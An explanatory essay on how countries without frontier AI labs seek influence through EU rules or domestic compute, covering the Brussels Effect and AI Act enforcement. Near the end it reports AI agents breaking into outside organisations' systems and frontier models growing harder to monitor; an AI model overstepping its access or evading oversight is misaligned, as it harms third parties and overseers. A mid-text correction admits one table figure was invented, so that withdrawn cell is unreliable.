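# Setting rules or building frontier AI: how countries without leading AI labs can gain influence

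## What choice do countries without a leading AI lab face?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest models, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Most other countries buy, rent or download what these companies decide to release. In this debate, a middle power is a country or bloc with a large economy but no frontier AI company under its own control, such as the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan or South Korea.

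Definitions of "middle powers" vary. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from a London foreign-policy institute, defines them as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China on AI but still want to influence its development and governance. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) suggests using the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand, which includes India and Brazil. The five cases above fit both definitions.

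*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries without frontier AI face a dilemma. A state that runs its economy and defence on American or Chinese models depends on a supplier that can copy sensitive data, withhold the best models, worsen the terms or cut off service. If it limits its use of those models to avoid these risks, it becomes weaker as countries with frontier AI pull ahead in productivity, science and military operations. The paper proposes that middle powers build models jointly. The dilemma is most severe if frontier models stay well ahead of cheap alternatives. Chatham House notes that sceptics doubt how soon and how much AI will transform economies.

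### Britain's odd position

Google DeepMind, one of the few labs at the frontier, has its headquarters in London, but Google, a Californian company, bought it in 2014. Whether Britain is an AI power therefore depends on how much influence it gains from hosting the headquarters.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between AI companies headquartered in a country and AI work done there under foreign ownership. Swiss companies hold nine of the recorded supply-chain positions, while activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position held by its firms and four located in its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Neither connection on its own establishes government control. DeepMind resembles the Vietnamese case because its work is done in Britain but its ultimate owner is abroad.

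The British government can tax and regulate Google's London office and recruit from it. But Google decides where to train the models, who may buy them and when, and it is subject to American law, including export controls. The UK therefore counts as a middle power, though an unusual number of frontier researchers work there. Aspen Digital, a technology-policy programme, also calls the UK a middle power. It credits the country with "immense convening power" and the ability to attract global talent, but doubts that those people stay.

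### What a frontier developer needs

Compute means the specialised chips, and the data centres that house them, that developers use to train and run AI models. Very few companies supply the chips. Nvidia, an American designer, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. According to the *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a project that writes scenarios about Europe and AI, the supply chain already works close to its maximum. If so, each chip that goes to a European data centre leaves one fewer for other regions.

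The amount of computing power a country would need to buy also keeps growing. According to *AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a country that wanted to keep buying 5% of each year's new supply would have to buy 2.5 times as much computing power next year as this year, and about six times as much the year after. Cheaper computing offsets part of the added cost.

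Chips need electricity, and the wait for it seems to matter more than the price. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. A site that size is large, but now too small for frontier training. For an American site, a one-year delay costs about $550 million out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, while doubling the electricity price costs $441 million. The paper estimates that it takes 22 months to get from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates leave out early land permits, and a long war in the Gulf would invalidate the Emirati one. The paper describes its conclusions as tentative, but the order of the countries as meaningful.

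The capital comes mostly from companies. In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the biggest American technology firms to spend some $670 billion on compute that year, about 2% of US GDP, and the world to spend almost $1 trillion. A single lab can take on commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Drawing on Anthropic's stock-market filing, Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reported a compute bill of $518 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025. A month later Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put the company's commitments at $441 billion. The two totals differ, but even the lower one is 27 times the $16.3 billion of revenue that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported for the first half of 2026.

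Money and chips are not enough without people who know how to use them. Abecassis and colleagues point to Meta, which had plenty of compute and data but still struggled to reach the frontier. They think this was partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. They are encouraged that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left long ago, such as a French scientist who has spent fifteen years in San Francisco, and it is hard to persuade them to move back.

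Better models bring in more customers, whose payments fund the next model. Unlike the cost of running a model, the cost of training it does not rise with the number of users, so a developer in Seoul that sold only to Koreans would face the same training bill as a competitor that sold to the whole world. Chinese firms have not yet matched the revenue of American ones. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

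Some evidence suggests that better methods can make up for smaller scale. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small model trained on carefully pruned and curated data, achieves results comparable to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Abecassis and colleagues similarly point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came near the frontier for less money. Both examples concern catching up with existing models rather than leading. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone.

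### Where the world's compute is

Much of the writing on this subject cites an American share of AI compute of about 75%. That figure comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 comparison of the performance of GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips) in each country. Epoch AI's newest estimate, dated 27 October 2026, instead uses customs records to work out where AI compute has ended up since 2022. A Taiwanese news report on the new data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), also gives the American share for the first half of 2026 alone.

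| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | – | Epoch AI |
| Compute acquired since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | – | Epoch AI |
| Compute acquired in the first half of 2026 | 78% | – | – | 何 |
| Data-centre capacity in gigawatts, 2026 | just over 80% (remainder includes other regions) | about 11% | about 5% | Europe 2031 |

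**Correction to the table above:** the US figure in its last row has no source; I made it up, and that cell should be blank. This version replaces the table:

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | – | Epoch AI |
| Compute acquired since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | – | Epoch AI |
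| Compute acquired in the first half of 2026 | 78% | – | – | 何 |
| Data-centre capacity in gigawatts, 2026 | – | about 11% | about 5% | Europe 2031 |

The 75% and 72% estimates count different things, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the American share fell. The 78% estimate for early 2026 suggests that the American lead is growing. China's share depends heavily on the unit. 何 gives 18% by number of chips, while Europe 2031 gets about 5% when it counts computing power instead of gigawatts, because Chinese chips do less computation with the same electricity.

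Europe's 5% is down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025, although Europe produces roughly a quarter of world GDP. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the EU alone below 5%. By their estimate, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana.

Figures for individual middle powers are scarcer. Abecassis and colleagues put the combined computing capacity of the G7 without the United States (the UK, Canada, Japan, France, Germany and Italy) at the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, against 1,079,000 for the United States. Their chart covers less than a tenth of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's world total, so the ratio is a rough guide at best. South Korea had no major publicly known cluster in operation when Phillips-Robins and colleagues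 wrote, yet Stanford HAI counts five notable models from the country in 2025, against 50 from the United States and 30 from China, though "notable" is a much lower standard than "frontier".

The compute located in a country may also belong to foreign companies. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, including machines in other countries. Much of that compute does not serve frontier developers, Epoch AI notes, although the top labs' share may grow a great deal within a few years. A small national share therefore does not by itself rule out training a strong model, but it leaves little to spare for hospitals, universities and others who want the same chips.

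### Two routes

One option is for a government to write rules for AI models and make compliance a condition of selling to its citizens and companies. The EU's AI Act is the leading example. A foreign developer must weigh the cost of complying against the revenue it would lose by staying out of the market. If it complies, it may follow the rules everywhere because one set of practices is cheaper than two, which is one form of what scholars call the Brussels Effect. The government needs lawyers, technical staff who can judge a developer's tests, and a market that developers want to sell in, but it doesn't need a large stock of chips.

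The other route is to try to build frontier AI that is trained and run under the country's own jurisdiction and control. A government funds or attracts data centres, reserves compute for its own researchers and backs domestic companies. It may choose a national champion, a domestic company that it supports for strategic reasons. It may settle for a fast follower, a developer that stays some months behind the frontier at lower cost. Or it may share the cost with other states, as Abecassis and colleagues propose, citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan, with its promise of sovereign AI infrastructure, is an example of this route.

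### Four aims inside the word "influence"

Governments on both routes say they want influence over AI. "Influence" covers at least four aims, and a policy can achieve one while missing another.

A government may want to change how developers build and test frontier models. Suppose South Korea required a month of outside safety tests before any new model went on sale. A developer that valued the Korean market might comply and fix any faults the tests found for all its users. The rule could therefore improve safety, but Korean companies would get access to each model a month after their American competitors.

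Reliable access is an aim in its own right, and the United Arab Emirates has pursued it by siding with Washington. It became the first international partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, which Chatham House describes as alignment from a position of strength. Hosting data centres does not give Abu Dhabi a say in how OpenAI trains or tests its models. Its access also lasts only as long as American policy allows, a risk AI Frontiers warns middle powers about generally.

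Other governments mainly want a share of the income. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt data centre can bring in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If an American company owns such a data centre in Finland, the Finnish state collects tax and local firms get work, but Finland has no guaranteed access because the owner decides whose models run there and who may use them. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent with a large share of the world's compute, but that argument is about compute the continent owns.

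The last aim is a voice in international agreements. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where President Emmanuel Macron presented AI as a question of sovereignty. Hosting gave France a say in the diplomatic agenda. However, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing declaration, and it did not require developers to change how they build or test models.

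## How can one market's rules bind AI developers elsewhere?

The EU has no legal power over how a San Francisco company treats its customers in Brazil, but European rules often change what companies do on other continents. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels Effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. She argues that companies follow European rules elsewhere because keeping one set of practices can be cheaper than keeping two.

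The Brussels Effect is *de facto* when companies apply EU rules abroad although no law there requires it. It is *de jure* when other governments write similar rules into their own law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, had both effects. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users two of the GDPR's main rights: to have their data deleted and to take it to another service. They also count six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, that had already adopted similar rules.

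Siegmann and Anderljung extended Bradford's theory to AI while the AI Act was still a draft. They split several of her conditions into smaller parts and added the condition that the regulated companies must sell in many countries. EU rules on chemicals spread because the chemicals trade is global, while EU rules on metals did not because most metal companies sell close to home. Frontier AI looks more like chemicals, since a handful of companies sell the same models across much of the world. So few companies may also settle on the same response, as Google and Facebook did when they applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide.

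### Bradford's five conditions

In Bradford's theory, market forces spread a regulator's rules abroad if the regulator has a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and strict standards, if the targets of the rules cannot move away, and if it is costly to make separate versions of a product for different markets. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, checked the AI Act against all five conditions and expected a limited effect, mainly for high-risk uses of AI and for the most powerful general-purpose models.

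Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world's AI market, based on its share of AI spending in 2021 (about 20%), of the software market (22%) and of world GDP (15%). These figures cover AI in general, before ChatGPT. More recent figures for one frontier developer, Anthropic, come from its preparations to sell shares. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Deutscher's *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts total revenue for the year at $4.6 billion. All foreign customers together therefore brought in about $1.5 billion, and the EU's part must be smaller. The geographic split may also be imprecise, because Eastmoney reports that about 47% of sales went through distributors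 such as Amazon and Google, whose own customers can be anywhere.

The amounts are growing very fast, though. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.5 billion. If a third of that came from outside the United States, foreign customers paid $3.8 billion in three months, two and a half times as much as in all of 2025. Much of the cost of complying with a rule, such as writing documentation, does not grow with sales, so a developer that stays out of Europe gives up more each year.

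A large market gives a regulator little influence unless the regulator can tell whether developers comply. Almada and Radu think the EU can do this because it has decades of practice with product-safety law and brought in AI experts early. Siegmann and Anderljung describe a more mixed record. The European Commission's draft of the AI Act demanded training data that were "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible for any large dataset. Data-protection authorities issued 91 fines in the GDPR's first year and 990 in total by the end of 2021, including one of €746 million against Amazon. But 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters, were unresolved in 2021. The Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 extra staff for the AI Act. National staffing matters less for frontier AI,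 because the Commission's own AI Office now enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but the office still has to compete with the labs for people who can judge a safety test.

Strictness matters because a company that meets the most demanding rule usually meets the weaker ones too. The EU does not have to be strictest on everything. In early 2024, Almada and Radu found the Act stricter than other countries' practice on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the largest models, whose developers have extra duties. For recommender systems, which choose what people see online, some other jurisdictions had proposed tougher rules. The EU's lead lasts only until another large market passes stricter rules. If the two sets of rules conflict, the developer has to make a separate version of its product for each market.

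The companies and customers that the rules target must also be unable to escape them. Few consumers will leave the EU to get a better chatbot, and a developer gains nothing by moving its servers abroad, because the EU's AI Act applies wherever people use a system's output in the EU. Providers have some room to argue that a particular system is not high-risk, but much less room to dispute the systemic-risk label, which depends on a Commission decision or on thresholds such as the amount of computation used in training. Business customers are more mobile than consumers. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a manufacturer could move a factory abroad to avoid the rules on AI in machinery and still sell its goods in Europe, because the Act covers the machinery and not the goods it produces. The bigger gap for frontier AI is that a developer can keep its best model in-house and use it only for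 its own research outside the EU. A rule that works through access to European customers has little effect on that model, however dangerous it is.

Bradford's remaining condition, that the product is costly to split by market, is the hardest to judge for AI because a developer can quickly change a chatbot's interface for one country, but training a second frontier model is expensive.

### The developer's choice

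Suppose a country passes a new rule on AI models. A developer that sells there can comply only in that country and keep a second version for everyone else, comply worldwide, or leave the market. Let R be the profit it earns in that market, C the cost of complying there, D the cost of keeping a second version, and G the cost of complying worldwide, including in that country. Two versions cost C + D and one costs G. The developer picks the cheaper option, and leaves if both cost more than R.

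The figures in this table are invented, in billions of dollars:

| Case | R | C | D | C + D | G | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large market, rule cheap to extend | 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | One version worldwide |
| Large market, rule expensive to extend | 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | Two versions |
| Small market, rule cheap to extend | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Leaves |

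In the top row, the developer saves $0.2 billion by complying everywhere, and users in Brazil get the regulated version without any Brazilian law. In the bottom row, complying locally would cost $0.3 billion, less than the $0.5 billion the developer earns there, but it leaves because of the added cost of a second version.

The developer prefers one version when G < C + D, or equivalently when G − C < D. G − C is the extra cost of extending the rule from one market to all the others. So a rule can be very expensive and still spread if the developer pays the expense only once. A safety report that costs $1 billion to write adds $1 billion to both C and G, so it makes leaving the market more attractive but doesn't change the choice between one version and two.

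Siegmann and Anderljung make the same comparison with more terms. The extra cost of extending a rule includes compliance work that grows with the number of users, plus any sales the developer loses because foreign customers like the regulated product less. If those customers see EU compliance as a sign of quality, sales may rise instead, which lowers G. The cost of a second version includes duplicated development, separate compliance with other countries' rules, and checking where customers are. They expect this check to be cheap because a developer can look at a customer's internet address.

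Market size sets R, which determines whether the developer stays. It also affects whether the developer applies the rule elsewhere, because extending it adds more of the costs that grow with the number of users when most users live outside the market. A rule from a market with 20% of a developer's customers is therefore easier to extend to the rest than the same rule from a market with 2%.

R is hard to measure in practice. Anthropic made an operating loss in 2025, so it had no overall profit to divide among regions. The decision depends on how much European customers pay minus the cost of serving them, since the developer would have trained the model anyway. Much of the serving cost is also hard to avoid. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that the company owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute. According to Deutscher,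 80% of its planned compute spending is under contracts that it cannot cancel or must pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity. If it left Europe and the chips sat idle, it would lose nearly all its European revenue and save very little. But if customers elsewhere were waiting for those chips, it could sell them the same capacity and lose much less. Europe's leverage over frontier developers is therefore weaker when compute is scarce, unless the developer fears a rival will take its European customers and spend their money on a better model.

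The developer can also stay in the market and break the rule. The Commission's 2021 draft allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue for most breaches. For a hypothetical developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $2 billion. With a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be $0.4 billion, less than the $0.6 billion cost of complying in the top row of the table. The chance would have to exceed 30% for compliance to be cheaper. This calculation leaves out repeated fines, damage to the company's reputation and the regulator's power to take a product off the market, but it shows why enforcement staff matter as much as the size of the fine.

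In the bottom row of the table, a smaller middle power worth $0.5 billion to the developer cannot impose a rule that costs $0.6 billion to follow, because the developer would leave. Two such countries with an identical rule are worth $1 billion together, so the developer would stay. Their rules would have to be nearly identical, because each difference adds a new cost. One way to match them is for both countries to copy an existing EU rule, since the developer has already paid for most of the work of complying with it.

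### Why rules on training spread further than rules on deployment

Siegmann and Anderljung describe AI development as a sequence in which a company chooses data, trains a model, adapts it with further training on narrower examples, and finally adds filters and a user interface. The company can split its product into separate versions early or late in this sequence, and they call a split near the start "early forking". The earlier the split, the more work the company has to do twice.

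If the EU banned a type of data from training, a developer that wanted to keep using it elsewhere would have to split its product early, with a separate training run for each version. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, and note that the computation used to train leading models had doubled about every six months since around 2010. For a frontier model today, a second run would also tie up chips that the developer wants for its next model. Because separate versions would cost so much, the developer will either follow the rule everywhere or leave the EU market.

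Testing is similar in that a developer can test a model once and use the results everywhere. If a test shows that the model helps people make weapons, and the developer trains that ability out, users in every country get the safer model. But the developer can confine the benefit to Europe by leaving the model as it is and adding a filter for European users only. It can also release the model elsewhere first and test it later, before the European launch. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some companies to launch in other markets first. A rule that requires tests before a model goes on sale in Europe does not stop the developer from selling an untested model elsewhere in the meantime.

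Duties on deployment are the easiest to confine to one market. When EU rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla cut back Autopilot in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A company can also tell only its European users that they are talking to a machine. Duties that need staff are expensive to extend to other markets because their cost grows with the number of users. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 people checking posts in 2021, according to one report that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, and a requirement for human oversight of AI could also need more staff as users increase. Outright bans spread least through the market, since a company can remove the product from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere.

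Many companies build products on top of another company's general-purpose model. Almada and Radu argue that this makes it harder to offer a separate version for Europe, because a small firm that sells a hiring tool cannot produce a European version of the underlying model. The firm may instead pay the model's developer extra to comply. The developer can also prohibit the uses that the rules cover. OpenAI's terms for GPT-3 banned its use in decisions about credit, employment and housing, several of which the draft AI Act classed as high-risk. Such terms let a developer avoid the duties that come with high-risk uses, but not duties that apply to the general-purpose model itself, which the final Act added to the Commission's original draft.

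When a product is very costly to split into regional versions, a rule that is too strict can also drive the developer out of the market. Say a developer makes a profit of $4 billion in the EU and $20 billion elsewhere, and a training rule lowers its profit by the same percentage everywhere. At 10%, the rule costs $2.4 billion, and the developer complies to keep its $4 billion. At 20%, it costs $4.8 billion, and the developer leaves the EU. The break-even point is one sixth, the EU's share of the developer's profit. A modest rule on training can therefore affect models worldwide, but a rule that makes models much less useful may only deprive Europeans of them.

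Governments can also weaken the effect by accident. Companies that run separate products for a market have already paid for the split, and Siegmann and Anderljung give this as one reason Chinese rules rarely spread through companies' global operations. Laws that require firms to store or process data inside a country also encourage separate products, and a requirement to train systems for Europe only on European data would do the same if regulators applied it strictly. If Europe demanded its own data centres, data and model versions, keeping a different version for other markets would add less cost, and developers would have less reason to follow Europe's safety rules elsewhere.

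### How governments come to copy EU rules

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways in which EU rules get into other countries' law. A government may copy them because it thinks they are good, or because it lacks the staff to write its own. The EU may promote them in treaties and standards bodies. Companies that already follow them worldwide may lobby for equivalent laws at home, so that local competitors face the same costs. The EU may also make trade or market access depend on similar laws. Siegmann and Anderljung count any spread of rules from the EU as a Brussels Effect, so they can find one where Bradford, whose theory is about the pull of the market, would not.

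They thought copying by choice was plausible for AI, particularly in smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU and have no large AI companies of their own to object. They thought the US federal government was much less likely to follow, although California might. There is little evidence that corporate lobbying spreads EU rules, and they found only one scheme that had spread this way, a system for auditing companies' environmental management. They considered trade pressure implausible for AI because the Act lacked clauses rewarding countries that pass equivalent laws.

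Even a widely copied law may change little. More than a dozen countries adopted versions of the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, even though it had led to few significant court cases in the EU itself. A middle power that copies a law mainly gains the power to enforce it. A developer that already follows the EU's testing rules in Canada by choice can stop at any time. A Canadian law with the same rules would make stopping illegal and require little extra work from the developer. The drawback is that officials in Brussels, not Ottawa, will have chosen the rules.

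### Objections

Alex Engler, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, predicted in June 2022 that the Act would have a limited Brussels Effect. He argued that the effect depends on how easily a company can separate a system's European use from the rest. LinkedIn runs as a single network across countries, so its owner, Microsoft, would find it hard to apply European rules to its job recommendations in Europe alone. A company that builds a separate hiring model for each client and language can follow the Act for European clients and ignore it for the rest. Engler expected websites to tell users everywhere when they are talking to a chatbot, because the notice costs so little. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure, since showing it only to Europeans also costs little. In the cost comparison, both G − C and D are close to zero for such a notice, so minor factors like a company's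 reputation decide whether it is shown everywhere.

Engler's forecast does not settle the question for frontier AI, because he was writing about the draft Act and did not analyse general-purpose models. His test is still useful, though. The trained model is shared across countries, like LinkedIn's network, while the products built on it are separate, like the hiring models. This supports the view that rules on training will spread further than rules on use.

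His other point is a stronger argument against treating rule-making as influence. The Act leaves many technical details to European standards bodies, which work closely with international ones, and foreign companies and governments take part in that work. American makers of medical devices and Japanese makers of robots will therefore help decide what compliance means. The EU will have ensured that rules exist, but it won't be the only one setting them. If a developer helps write a European standard and then adopts it worldwide, the Brussels Effect will overstate the EU's influence.

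Almada and Radu accept that parts of the Act will spread, but worry that Europe will export weak protection for the values it wanted to promote if developers and governments elsewhere treat compliance as enough. The EU can pass laws only in areas where its member states have given it power, and protecting fundamental rights is not in itself one of them. The Commission therefore based the Act on the EU's power over the single market and built it on product-safety law, which treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. That formula works for a machine that may cut off a finger, but less well for many small acts of discrimination that add up, or for damage to democracy that nobody can quantify. Companies and private standards bodies also decide what abstract rights mean in practice.

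They see the same problem in the negotiations over an AI convention at the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU. The draft convention was based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and could have covered what the Act leaves out. But the EU authorised the Commission to push for a text compatible with the Act.

How serious this is depends on what other countries would have done otherwise. Copying the Act weakens protection if a government would have passed a strong law on rights, but adds some protection if it would have passed nothing. Almada and Radu themselves think copied laws are less likely to cause harm than company practice is, because most countries are free to add rights of their own. The objection is also weaker for frontier model testing, where the main concern is often physical harm, such as an attack with biological weapons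 that a model helped make. Product-safety law is better suited to that kind of harm, although nobody has good estimates of its probability.

Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher and former Hong Kong legislator, argued in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (November 2025) that the effect is weaker for AI than it was for social media and online shopping. He calls it relatively passive, because it depends on foreign companies wanting EU customers. The United States and China use subsidies and export controls, while Europe finds it much harder to agree on an industrial policy than on a law. Many countries also want their own restrictions on data, as well as models trained on their own languages and cultures. Within Europe, critics in France and Germany say that the AI Act burdens start-ups. Mok wants the EU to move from relying on its market to actively leading on global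 standards, together with other democracies, companies and civil society.

Mok writes that the European market's size and potential matter as much for AI as before, and he rests his case on fragmentation instead. Fragmentation does threaten the Brussels Effect, because if Japan, India and Brazil each use their own models, fewer people depend on the multinational developers that carry European rules abroad. But these national models are mostly well behind the frontier, so a Japanese company that wants the best model still has to buy it from one of a few foreign developers. If that developer has changed its training to satisfy the EU, the Japanese company gets the changed model too. Fragmentation should therefore weaken the Brussels Effect for ordinary AI products before it does so for frontier models. Subsidies and export controls raise a separate problem, because they involve governments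 that may not let their companies decide on cost alone.

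## What have Europe's AI rules changed so far?

By December 2026, developers of general-purpose AI models had been subject to obligations under the EU's AI Act for sixteen months, and the European Commission had been able to enforce those obligations for four. The clearest change so far is that the Commission can demand information that it could previously only request. There is much less evidence that the Act has changed how developers train or test their models, partly because most leading developers had already promised to do things similar to what it requires.

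### What the Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Its duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops a model and offers it under its own name. According to the European Commission's July 2026 press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, every provider must document its model, share some of that information with authorities and with companies that build on the model, and have a copyright policy. Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of free, open-source models can skip most of the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk".

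The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would reach that threshold in about a month. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, estimates that 5 to 15 providers worldwide have exceeded it. A provider that does so must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, for example because of their abilities or number of users. Training compute is only a rough guide to risk, since better methods produce the same abilities with less of it, but developers can estimate it before training starts.

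Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples of such harm include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control over the AI. The Act does not define how much risk is acceptable. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

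### How the Code of Practice turns this into steps

Experts appointed by the Commission wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with input from about a thousand companies, researchers and civil-society groups, and published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk.

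Under the safety chapter, a developer training a model above the threshold first sends the AI Office a framework describing how it will measure each risk, what level it will accept and which safeguards it will use. It then tests the model for at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators, though the Code allows exceptions, such as when the developer cannot find qualified ones. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

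By the time the model goes on sale in the EU, the developer must normally have given the AI Office a report on it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that the developer must state in this report whether it has used the model to develop or test other models. The developer must also outline how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. After release, the developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of the model, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

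The developer doesn't need the AI Office to approve any of this before the model goes on sale. The developer sets its own limits and decides whether it has stayed within them, so the Code mostly requires it to explain its decision to a regulator. That is weaker than the month of outside testing in the earlier Korean example, but it also delays European users' access less.

The Code's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but no leading Chinese developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

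A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, still has the same legal duties under the Act but must show in some other way that it meets them. For signatories, the Code mainly provides a predictable way to prove compliance. xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk, which looks like the most demanding, but rejected the one that affects what data it can train on. Its choice is a small piece of evidence about how burdensome each chapter is for companies.

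### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them, and order providers to reduce risks. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this matters little for frontier developers because they replace their models often. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that delayed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, did not change these dates.

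The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. The names of two recipients became public in October, so news reports from that month can give the impression that enforcement began then.

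Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reported that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright but sent requests about safety and security only to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not say how many or which ones, and explained that the Commission was already in close contact with others. The safety questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and how developers monitor a model's use after release.

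The Commission requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents in the summer of 2026 in which their AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing the broadcaster Euronews, reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found these insufficient. On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the request, and the Commission held a special meeting with its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent more questions in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

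On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. So far, the Commission has used the mildest of its new powers, and no frontier developer has paid a fine or lost access to the European market under these rules.

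For a fast-growing company, the fine may be a weaker threat than it looks, because the Act calculates the maximum from turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's reported 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could be at most about $138 million. That is a little over one day's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, when the company took in roughly $126 million a day. A fine imposed in 2027 could be much larger, because revenue for the first half of 2026 alone would raise the limit to about $490 million.

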